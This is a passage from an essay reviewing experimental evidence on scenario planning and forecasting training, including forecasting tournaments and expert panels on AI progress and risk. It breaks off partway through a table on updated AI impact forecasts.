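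The opposite error is to multiply the probabilities in this one story and take the result, 17%, as the total chance that people lose control. They could also lose it in ways the story leaves out. A government might hand an AI system control of its weapons without any sudden jump in progress. If a reader thinks people would still lose control by another route 20% of the time when the chain breaks, her total is 17% plus a fifth of the remaining 83%. That is about a third, or about twice the figure for the chain alone.

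A sceptic can also make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting the story into more steps. Ten steps at 70% each give a combined chance of 3%. But if those ten steps come from cutting five 70% steps in half, each should get about 84%, since a smaller claim is easier to satisfy. Anyone who keeps answering 70% out of caution lowers the forecast without learning anything about AI.

A workshop that presents a single chain of events can easily lead participants to overestimate its likelihood. Listing other routes corrects the opposite error, underestimation, and organisers of scenario workshops have long claimed that working through several futures has this kind of benefit.

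### Do several scenarios reduce overconfidence?

Schoemaker (1993, *Multiple scenario development*) suggested that scenario planning can use one bias to offset another, leading overconfident people to widen the narrow ranges they give for their estimates. For example, a manager who writes a detailed account of her market share collapsing will overestimate the chance of a collapse, and so widen her range to include it.

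Schoemaker tested how scenarios change judgment in experiments with business administration students. In one, students gave ranges for figures connected with strategic issues they had chosen themselves, such as a profit margin, and the ranges widened after they used scenarios. There was no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges because being asked twice for the same estimate suggests that the first answer was too narrow. In another experiment, which Crawford summarises, students wrote one-page scripts leading to extreme high and low outcomes, and their ranges narrowed. Schoemaker thought this was because they had stopped believing in the extremes.

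Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast things such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. People who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. Two conflicting scenarios raised confidence as much as one did.

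The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the width of a range and a feeling of confidence are different measures. Crawford reports that Kuhn and Sniezek's participants gave wider ranges after reading a high and a low scenario and narrower ones after reading a single scenario. A person can recognise that more values are possible and still feel better informed. The extra confidence could be a problem for public deliberation, since people who feel well informed may be less inclined to listen.

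Crawford found three publications that compared the confidence of people who had and had not read scenarios, and in all three the scenario readers were more confident. In one of them, by Schnaars and Topol, reading several scenarios did not make forecasts more accurate. Judging from these experiments, reading scenarios tends to make people more confident without giving them any reason to be.

### Freight experts and the scenario they drew

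The most realistic study took place in the American freight industry. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran three workshops for public agencies that were deciding what to build for the next thirty years. The participants, invited for their knowledge of the region, included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. Organisers told them that the agency would use their advice.

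Some days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each proposed investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned experts to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group, and sent them a detailed brochure about it. On the morning of the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed what it would mean for the region and judged the investments. Experts divided 100 points among useful projects, vetoed up to three wasteful ones and explained their votes. They then answered the original questions again. After lunch, everyone watched all the videos, heard the other groups' judgments, discussed which projects would be useful in every scenario and answered the questions a third time.

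| | Study I | Study II | Study III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | State transport department | Ocean port | Federal transport agency |
| What experts judged | 16 investments | 15 investments | Ways to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure |
| Answers compared, start to end | 343 pairs | 285 pairs | 351 pairs |
| What changed | 55.1% of judgments | 69.5% of judgments | Share choosing the least flexible option fell from 65.2% to 50.1% |
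| What stayed about the same | Spread of answers across confidence levels | Average confidence: 0.811 before, 0.814 after | The least flexible option remained the most popular |

Most experts changed their judgment on many of the projects, where a change meant switching between yes and no or becoming more or less sure. Those who became surer balanced those who became less sure, and Phadnis and colleagues conclude that using several scenarios does not consistently raise or lower confidence. The study does not measure calibration. The value of a rail line over thirty years was unknown, so nobody can say whether the experts were right to be 81% sure.

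None of the workshops had a control group. People who answer the same question twice within a week on a seven-level confidence scale will often pick a different level the second time, even if nothing has happened in between, and this must account for some of the 69.5%. In Study I, support for the investments also fell from 274 to 249 of the 343 judgments, and the scenarios may or may not have been the reason.

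The answers that experts gave at midday, when they had worked through only one scenario, are more informative. In Study II, experts changed 62 judgments about projects that their group had found useful in its scenario, and 39 of these (63%) became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. They also changed 70 judgments about projects that their group had found wasteful, and 48 of these (69%) became less favourable, compared with 53% of all changed judgments.

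These are moderate shifts. A simple binomial calculation suggests that gaps this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time for the useful projects and 0.6% for the wasteful ones. This is weaker evidence than the "less than 0.1%" that Phadnis and colleagues report, and probably weaker still because each expert supplied many of the judgments. The experts' own votes also determined which projects counted as useful. If a persuasive colleague had turned a group against a port for reasons unrelated to the scenario, the port would have received vetoes and the group's private opinion of it would also have fallen. A cleaner test would compare different groups' opinions of the same port.

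Even so, the result is consistent with the worry that training spreads particular stories about the future. The questions were about whether the agency should make the investment and mentioned no scenario. The experts knew that colleagues in other rooms were working on different futures, but their advice still shifted towards the scenario they had received. Phadnis and colleagues do not say whether this shift had disappeared by the end of the afternoon, which is what an organiser most needs to know.

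Experts who were completely sure of an answer beforehand changed it about 36% of the time in both studies, compared with averages of 56% and 71%. Some of this difference comes from the scale, because a person at the top cannot become any surer. But the difference also suggests that scenarios have the least effect on people who are already certain.

In Study III, the 27 experts chose between four ways of investing, which ranged from committing to particular projects to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. The share choosing one of the more flexible options rose from 12.3% to 23.1%, and the share choosing the most flexible rose from 7.4% to 11.4%. The organisers had pointed out in the questionnaire how flexible each option was and led a discussion of which projects would be useful in every scenario. The experts may have learned to value flexibility or worked out what the workshop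 was encouraging.

Flexibility is often sensible for AI policy, because rules that a regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in would suit more futures than a fixed rule written for one of them. But a preference for flexibility can also be a reason to put off a decision that will be harder to make later, and the experiment does not distinguish between these two cases.

### When a pair of scenarios made forecasts worse

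In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) report a forecasting experiment with 68 business students at Bilkent University. Each student saw graphs of twenty weeks of demand for six phones and tablets and forecast the next week's demand for each product. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so they knew the best forecast was always 125.

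The students were randomly assigned to three groups. One saw only the graphs, another also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the third read strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews and favourable economic conditions, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

The forecasts of students without scenarios were off by 16.9 units on average. Those of students with mild scenarios were off by 24.3 and those of students with strong ones by 23.4, so scenarios made the errors about 40% larger. Standard forecasting software, working from the same graphs, was off by 10.7. The students also decided how many of each product to make, and those with scenarios made worse decisions because their forecasts were worse.

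The scenarios did not correct overconfidence either. Students said how sure they were that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and from this the researchers worked out how much variation each student expected. Of 408 such estimates, 402 were too low. Students without scenarios expected about the same variation in the steady products as in the erratic ones, though the erratic ones varied twice as much, and students who read scenarios did no better.

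A calculation of what drove the forecasts suggests why. Even without scenarios, students gave far too much weight to the latest week. If that week's sales were 10 units above the product's average, they forecast about 11 units too many. With scenarios, they forecast about 15 too many, as if half of the latest movement would happen again. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students focused on whichever scenario matched the latest movement and discounted the other, so that a drop in sales, for example, made the supplier dispute seem to be coming true.

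The experiment was an unfavorable test of scenarios, because the supposed supplier dispute had no effect on demand and attention to it could only do harm. A real manager would want to know about a real dispute. But people reading about the future of AI often face the same temptation as the students. A scenario of rapid progress looks like a forecast coming true after an impressive new model is released, and a scenario in which AI stalls looks that way after a disappointing one. If the news contains a lot of noise, a pair of scenarios may make people react to it more strongly.

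Afterwards, the students who had received scenarios gave an average score of about 4.3, on a scale from 1 to 5, to the statement that scenarios had been useful for constructing forecasts. This is the clearest evidence that organisers should not treat favourable exit surveys as a sign of better judgment.

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, the students read both scenarios before making one overall forecast. In a related experiment, reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people judged what would happen if a particular scenario came true. They gave more extreme answers, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen a scenario pointing the other way. Logically, the second scenario should have made no difference, since they were asked to assume that the first came true. Placing "AI cures most diseases" beside "AI escapes control"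 in a public workshop might therefore make each one look more extreme than it would on its own.

### When scenarios improved decisions

Scenarios have done better in experiments that scored decisions instead of forecasts. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), people used a computer tool to recommend a way of managing a fishery with several conflicting goals and a very uncertain future. The tool presented the uncertainty to some as scenarios and to others as forecasts. Those who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures, mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

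In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded as gains or losses. For example, a technology that spares 200 of a company's 600 jobs sounds better than one that destroys 400, although the outcome is the same. Students who used scenario planning were less susceptible to this bias. They also rated the quality of their decisions higher than students who used traditional planning tools did. Crawford notes that the full scenario process reduced framing bias more than a shortened version, which may have worked no better than no planning at all. The benefit may therefore depend on going through the full process, in which case a one-hour session may not provide it.

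The students rated the quality of their own decisions, so those ratings deserve no more trust than the exit surveys in other studies. The framing result is stronger, because people who each see only one wording cannot easily fake consistency across wordings. It could matter in public debate about AI, where news reports may present the same forecast as a 10% chance of catastrophe or a 90% chance of avoiding one.

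*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) reports the newest experiment to test scenario planning against a clear standard of success. Players managed a simulated business over several rounds. At some point their working strategy stopped working, and they had to switch to win. Those who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to adopt the winning one. The exercise was less effective for players who had been very successful with the old strategy, much as the most confident freight experts changed their minds least.

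This comes close to testing whether people update on evidence, but every player in the game eventually needed to switch, so any exercise that made people readier to switch would have looked helpful. For Goodwin and colleagues' students, nothing had changed, and the best response to the latest figure was almost no response. Scenario work may just make people readier to change course, which helps when the world has changed but hurts when it hasn't. An experiment could test this by making the old strategy stop working for half of the players and giving the rest only a run of bad luck.

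### What participants read beforehand

Organisers usually send participants background reading, and Crawford's own experiments suggest that this can shape the scenarios they write. Participants in Britain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States read short descriptions of an organisation, such as a zoo or a confectionery company. Some read a version that emphasised threats, and others read one with a less threatening business environment. They then followed steps from a common scenario-building method, such as listing the forces that might affect the organisation and linking causes to effects. Crawford concludes that a very small change in the information could bias several parts of the process. She acknowledges that the experiments had no control conditions, so they compare one slanted briefing with another and cannot show how far either is from a neutral one.

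A later summary of this research, *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning*, says that participants included managers and executives as well as postgraduate students, and that real but one-sided information could dramatically alter how they saw the future. It adds that the biases may be consistent enough for facilitators to use them to nudge participants. An organiser with a cause could also use them this way.

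What participants read before a workshop may shape the futures they write there, even though writing their own may seem to avoid spreading ready-made stories. If people in a session on AI first read about an AI-enabled cyberattack, they may fill their scenarios with attacks, and an organiser could then present the results as what the public fears.

### Can experiments test foresight at all?

Many foresight scholars would give these results little weight because they think a laboratory removes what makes a scenario exercise work. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg made a similar argument about business strategy in 1977. David Byrne and Gill Callaghan, who write about complex systems, object to the idea that an outcome has one cause that a trial can isolate. On this view, researchers learn little about a team that spends months rethinking its business by showing a student two paragraphs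 about a mobile phone.

Crawford searched the literature up to 2018 and found that 16 of 748 documents tested how scenario work affects people's thinking. The laboratory studies nearly all used students and typically lasted a day or less, while studies in organisations most often lasted about three months. All the student studies assigned people to groups at random, but many of those in organisations did not. The studies that resemble real scenario planning therefore mostly give the weakest evidence about cause and effect.

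Derbyshire and colleagues argue that parts of scenario planning can be tested separately, and compare it to treating an illness with both social and biological causes. Doctors may expect medicine and social support to work better together, but researchers can still test each alone and then the combination. They also describe research by Audia, Locke and Smith on companies that kept their old strategies after their industries changed. After studying company records, the team suspected that past success kept managers from seeing the need to change. They then gave two groups the same task, telling one that the company had done well and the other that it had done badly, and found that past success made people slower to change.

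Case studies can reveal possibilities that nobody would have thought to test, but organisers mostly write them about successes. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls success stories about scenario planning extremely weak evidence because they do not show where the method stops working, and examines a failed project instead.

A harder problem is interpreting an experiment whose result differs from an earlier one's. Derbyshire and colleagues distinguish direct replication, which repeats an experiment as exactly as possible, from conceptual replication, which tests the same idea by other means or in another setting. They consider conceptual replication more realistic for scenario planning, where the people and the problem differ every time, and do not think a different result refutes the original.

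Supporters could explain away any failed experiment by pointing to a difference in setting. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that a real effect should appear more often than not. They use this rule to reject Schoemaker's well-known theory that the conjunction fallacy widens people's ranges. They could not reproduce his result in a similar experiment, and they count Phadnis and colleagues' finding of unchanged confidence as further evidence against the theory. The second point is weaker because the freight experts in that study rated their confidence in yes-or-no advice and did not state ranges for numbers.

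Experimenters' use of students also matters less when the results are applied to the general public than when they are applied to a company like Shell. Derbyshire and colleagues object that students poorly represent the executives who normally do scenario planning, and that some of Schoemaker's questions, such as how many medals a country would win at the Olympics, had nothing to do with managing a company. But citizens at a public workshop on AI are much like the students. They have no special knowledge, they work for a few hours, and many are reading scenarios that somebody else wrote. Their situation is closer to a short laboratory session than to a three-month project in an oil company.

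Rigorous experiments would also be easier with the public than inside companies. Derbyshire and colleagues want researchers to select participants at random from the people the method is meant for, then randomly assign them to take part or not. Inside a company this is nearly impossible, because the two groups will talk to each other. Organisers of citizens' panels already select strangers by lot, and could put them into separate workshops so that the groups never meet.

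### Designing a workshop around the results

The experiments cover the four reasoning skills unevenly. They often measure confidence, but only Goodwin and colleagues compare it directly with a known truth. Healey and Hodgkinson's game and the students' overreaction to recent sales both involve updating on evidence. The fishery and freight studies test whether people consider several outcomes when they choose, but not whether they can describe different futures themselves. None of the experiments scored how well people stated their assumptions, although writing scenarios should give plenty of practice at it. The Good Judgment Project's test of a scenario lesson against real events belongs with the scored forecasting trials.

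A single vivid scenario is a poor way to teach people to reason. Imagining an event makes it seem more likely, and people who read only one scenario gave narrower ranges in their estimates. The freight experts' advice also moved towards the future they had drawn. Someone might still use a single scenario to rehearse an emergency, but should not ask participants afterwards how likely the emergency is.

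Using several scenarios helps mainly by improving decisions. People chose fishery plans that suited more futures, freight experts became more open to flexible spending, and players abandoned a failing strategy sooner. But reading several scenarios has not reliably reduced overconfidence, and the students in Goodwin and colleagues' study would have forecast better without them. Organisers who want participants to give good probabilities need to teach that skill separately.

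Giving each scenario equal time is sensible, though no experiment has varied the time directly. Goodwin and colleagues made their optimistic and pessimistic scenarios about the same length, but students still seem to have attended mostly to the one that fitted the latest figures. So people probably need to work on each scenario, not just read it. Goodwin and colleagues suggest appointing someone to argue for the neglected scenario, or giving opposite scenarios to independent groups before anyone decides. They also mention research by Newby-Clark and colleagues in which people who wrote their own scenarios were less overconfident.

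Participants can easily check their own probabilities. If they give a probability to each scenario, they should add a line for "none of these" and make the total 100%. If they give a probability to a chain of events, they should multiply the probabilities of the steps, then ask how else the same outcome could come about. These checks will expose some of the mistakes people make when a story is convincing, though they won't show which figure is right.

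Organisers of a public workshop on AI could do most of this in a single day. They would randomly assign participants to three rooms. In the morning, one room would work on a future where AI progress stalls, one on a future where AI does most office work under human control, and one on a future where people lose control of a powerful system. After lunch, each room would present its future to the others and answer questions. Everyone would give their opinion on the same few policies on arrival, at midday and at the end of the day. Differences between the rooms at midday would show how much working on a single scenario shifts opinion, and differences at the end of the day would show how much of that shift remained after people heard the other scenarios.

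With twenty people in each room, the comparison would detect only a very large difference between rooms, about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per scenario, and somewhat more because people in the same room influence each other. Organisers could reach that number by repeating the day four or five times in different towns and pooling the answers.

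## Randomised trials of forecasting training

Most experiments on scenarios could show that people changed their minds but not whether they were right to, because nobody knew the true answers. In a forecasting tournament, organisers can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. If they also randomly assign some participants to training beforehand, the difference in scores between the groups estimates the training's effect.

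### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. For each possible outcome they take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Then they add up the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning an election, and so a 10% chance of losing. If the candidate wins, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If the candidate loses, it is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% on questions with two outcomes scores 0.5.

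Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A person who believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect to score 0.42 if she says 70%, 0.60 if she says 100%, and 0.50 if she says 50%.

Calibration is only part of a good score. For example, suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and the event happens in 30 of them. The first knows only how often such events happen and answers 30% every time. He is perfectly calibrated, and his average score is 0.42. The second gives 80% on 30 of the questions, where the event happens 24 times, and 9% on the other 70, where it happens 6 times. She is about as well calibrated as he is, but she gets a better score of 0.21 because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability researchers call resolution.

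### Two lessons of 45 minutes

The Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA forecasting tournament, tested its lessons on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. In September 2011 the project randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 who could discuss the questions online. Each lesson took about 45 minutes, and volunteers could look at it again during the year.

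Chang and colleagues set out what the two lessons taught. Each had an acronym:

- Scenario training was QUEST: question your views, use plausible best and worst cases, explore assumptions, consider several of them, and take heed of biases. It also taught people to keep their probabilities consistent, so that a full set of alternatives never adds up to more than 100%.
- Probability training was CHAMP: comparison classes (how often things of this kind happen), historical trends, averaging several estimates, mathematical models, and predictable biases such as overconfidence.

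One question in the first year was whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being prime minister of Italy before 1 January 2012. A volunteer using CHAMP would start with how often Italian prime ministers lose office within four months, then adjust. A volunteer using QUEST would work out how Berlusconi might lose office and how he might keep it, and identify the assumptions behind each scenario.

Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise a forecast until the question closed. The table gives average Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made the forecast. Nobody received the scenario lesson on its own in Year 2, so those cells are empty.

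| Who forecast, and when | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Year 1, alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Year 1, alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, team, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Year 1, team, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, team, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
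| Year 2, alone, first week | 0.46 | | 0.42 |
| Year 2, alone, middle two weeks | 0.39 | | 0.36 |
| Year 2, alone, last week | 0.26 | | 0.24 |
| Year 2, team, first week | 0.38 | | 0.40 |
| Year 2, team, middle two weeks | 0.32 | | 0.28 |
| Year 2, team, last week | 0.16 | | 0.16 |

Probability training and scenario training both beat no training in Year 1, and probability training beat scenario training (p = .026). The gains are real but small. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives 55% to the outcome that happens scores 0.40, and someone who gives it 58% scores 0.36. The superforecasters, the top 2% of the first year's volunteers, worked together in Year 2. They scored 0.25 in the first week, 0.19 in the middle and 0.07 in the last week, and this last score is equivalent to giving 81% to the outcome that happens.

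It is less clear whether probability training is better than scenario training. In an analysis limited to people who had answered more than 30 questions, Chang and colleagues found gains of 11% for scenario training and 10% for probability training. Both lessons helped in both analyses.

The scenario lesson improved forecasts, even though students in Goodwin and colleagues' experiment forecast worse after reading scenarios. The Good Judgment volunteers learned to build their own best and worst cases, check that their probabilities added up, and avoid predicting too much change. The students were only given two stories to read. The Good Judgment trial therefore supports teaching scenario thinking together with rules about probability, but it does not show that imagining futures improves forecasts by itself.

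### What the lesson improved

Trained volunteers continued to outperform untrained ones on new questions each year, scoring 12% better in Year 2, 6% in Year 3 and 7% in Year 4. Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6 to 11%, although their own figure for Year 2 is 12%. The lesson changed from year to year but never took more than an hour.

Two features of the analysis could make the training look more effective than it was. First, Chang and colleagues left out everyone who had answered too few questions, which in Year 1 left 152 untrained volunteers but only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. If the groups started out about equal in size, the training may have put some people off, and those who stayed would tend to be keener. But Mellers and colleagues kept nearly all the volunteers in their analysis and still found the gain. Second, many people returned each year, so a group's later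 advantage could partly reflect who chose to come back. Comparing only new recruits avoids this problem. Trained recruits beat untrained ones by 10% in Year 2, 3% in Year 3 and 7% in Year 4. None of these differences is statistically significant alone, but a standard method of combining them gives a probability of less than 1 in 100 of seeing results this strong if the training had no effect.

The tournament measured calibrated probabilities best of the four reasoning skills. Forecasters were overconfident with or without training, but those with training were less so. The evidence that training improved calibration is fairly weak (p = .04 in Year 1). Its effect on resolution, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, was much clearer, so training seems to have improved resolution at least as much as it reduced overconfidence. Overall, though, *Confidence Calibration in a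 Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, which covers three years of the tournament, reports that the volunteers' confidence roughly matched their accuracy.

Forecasters did worst when they felt certain. Their forecasts of 100% came true only about 70% of the time when made soon after a question opened, and about 90% of the time when made near its close. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of updating, since people who had been certain in the first weeks did not revise their forecasts.

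The tournament measured updating only by counting how often people revised their forecasts, which doesn't show whether the revisions were sensible or nervous. In Year 3, trained volunteers made 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.9. More frequent revision explained a small part of the lesson's benefit in Years 1 and 3, but Chang and colleagues could not confirm the link in the other two years.

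Scenario training taught two other skills, considering several outcomes and stating assumptions, but the trials scored only the accuracy of participants' probability estimates.

In Year 4 the researchers asked trained volunteers which principle they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that people explained with a comparison class scored much better than the rest. The political advice in the later version of the lesson, such as knowing the main players and the rules of institutions, made no difference. This suggests that comparison classes help, but people may use them more on easy questions, which often have plenty of past cases.

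### Lessons compared with teams

Working in a team helped at least as much as training. Tetlock and colleagues credit training with an improvement of about 10%, and collaborative teams and prediction markets with about the same. The table shows that in Year 1 training helped more at first and teams helped more later. In the first week, untrained people working alone scored 0.44. Probability training improved this to 0.40, while joining a team without training improved it only to 0.42. By the last week, training improved scores by 0.02 and teams by 0.09. Mellers and colleagues had expected something like this, since a comparison class is most useful before much news has arrived, whereas teammates can share articles as they come out. In Year 2, teams were ahead from the first week, perhaps because most of their members had taken part before.

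Team members had also received extra instruction in demanding evidence, explaining a forecast and criticising a colleague constructively. Part of the team effect therefore comes from this instruction, and the trial cannot separate that part from the effect of working together.

This is encouraging for deliberation, since teams became more accurate by arguing. Members of a citizens' panel also argue, but they don't get weekly scores, which the team members could see on a leaderboard and learn from over about eight months.

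Statistical methods for combining many people's forecasts produced a larger gain than training or teams. These methods gave some forecasters more weight and pushed the result away from 50%, and Tetlock and colleagues attribute a further 35% gain to them. They improve a group's final forecast without improving anyone's reasoning, so they are a poor substitute for public education.

### The volunteers

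Participants had to have a university degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The team recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They were 83% male and 76% American, and 64% had postgraduate training. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that participants knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence than the general population.

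People chosen at random would be very different from these volunteers. They might gain less because they would find the material harder, or gain more because they had more to learn. Slight evidence favours the second possibility. In Year 1, scenario training helped the most able volunteers slightly less than others, and in later years ability made no difference to the gains. But these comparisons were among graduates. The trial also paid participants up to $250 a year, and people who answer 65 questions about foreign politics for that amount probably enjoy doing so.

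### Humility and polarisation

Supporters of forecasting hope it will do more than improve accuracy. Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes (2019), in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, argue that people who turn slogans into probabilities, and then see how accurate those probabilities were, have to think critically about their own beliefs. They hypothesise that participants become more moderate, both in their own political attitudes and in those they attribute to the other side.

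In *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, an undergraduate thesis that Tetlock supervised at the University of Pennsylvania, Chen (2023) summarises their paper as showing that tournaments make people more moderate. Becoming more moderate is not always an improvement. If the evidence supports a 95% chance, someone who moves from 95% to 70% becomes more moderate but less accurate. A fair test would compare both attitudes and forecasting scores.

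Researchers used a later tournament to study ordinary people. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded it, says the aim was to learn how to promote intellectual virtues in debates over human progress. According to the University of Waterloo's *The tournament*, participants made forecasts about public health, war, the economy and climate one, two and twenty years ahead, every spring from 2022 to 2024. They saw their teammates' forecasts and could change their own. From the second year, some learned that they had scored among the best or the worst.

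Chen analysed the first year, with 518 members of the public. Each person made forecasts and then read the views of five supposed teammates, which were edited versions of experts' answers. Chen randomly assigned people to a set of views that agreed or a set that disagreed.

Chen's participants read five short texts once, and revised only 9.7% of their forecasts after seeing similar views and 6.7% after seeing diverse ones. Neither set made forecasts more accurate. Mellers and colleagues found that teams did forecast more accurately, but their team members talked to one another for months.

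People who had read similar views also felt warmer towards conservatives afterwards (46 against 40 out of 100). This is weak evidence, because Chen compared feelings towards three political groups and one of three comparisons could reach a p of about .03 by chance. The study also had no measure of these feelings from before the tournament and no group that made no forecasts, so it cannot show whether forecasting itself makes people warmer or colder.

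*Predicting progress*, which covers all three years and 520 people, reports that those who recognised the limits of their knowledge forecast better. They revised their forecasts more often and set better ranges. Accurate forecasters wrote about base rates and uncertainty, while inaccurate ones relied on general pessimism. Showing participants a variety of other people's predictions again made no difference.

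Humble people forecast well, but it does not follow that forecasting makes people humble. If the graduates of a forecasting course are open-minded, the course may only have attracted open-minded people. The finding about pessimism matters more for AI. It suggests that habitual pessimism is a kind of stock narrative, and that it makes people less accurate when they apply it to questions such as child mortality.

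### Experts and superforecasters on AI

The tournaments described so far covered elections, wars and the economy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran one on threats to humanity, including AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and discussing these threats in four stages. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

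According to the summary on the online reference site Longterm Wiki, experts and superforecasters hardly converged, even after discussion. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts on the subject, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither side moved much towards the other. By their own estimates, the best crux they found would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

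Cruxes had so little effect because people who find a danger unlikely usually find its warning signs unlikely too, so they expect to learn little. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, says that a particular warning sign would raise her estimate to 1%, and gives the sign a 5% chance of appearing. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to about 0.07% if the sign doesn't appear. On average, her estimate then moves by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

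The same people agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, whether through extinction or through great losses of population or wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come, which a public debate that asks only "Will AI destroy us?" would miss.

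### How the AI forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results, and the forecasts about AI were poor. Four questions asked how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. On a single yes-or-no question, those two forecasts would earn Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, close to the worst possible score of 2.

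The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on other subjects, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend continues. Predicting no change works well for most questions about the world but would have failed completely on AI.

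This points to a possible weakness in the training. The scenario lesson warned people against predicting too much change, which is good advice for geopolitics. It would also have helped with the tournament's questions on green technology, where both groups were far too optimistic. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A forecaster who applied the same caution to AI would have underestimated its progress. Comparison classes have the same problem, because the forecast depends on whether someone compares AI with hydrogen plants or with AI two years earlier.

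Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public each month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One survey included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The public group is weighted to match the American population, but it consists largely of people who had been active in earlier studies, so it is probably better informed than a random sample.

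Actual results soon exceeded some of the panel's forecasts, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who took part in the panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

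In summer 2025 LEAP also asked experts about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The news site Aigazine reports that the experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving one, or helping substantially, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts somewhat less, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This conclusion deserves some caution, because nearly all the misses concern how fast AI is improving and so are closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on jobs and economic growth by now. Todd also admits to underestimating progress. When it sped up after 2024, a sensible forecaster could suppose that it would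 fall back to the earlier rate. Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the two, but the faster one continued.

### Did anyone update?

LEAP repeats some questions, which shows whether people change their minds as evidence arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The survey ran in April and May 2026, nine months after the panel first answered the question.

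| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
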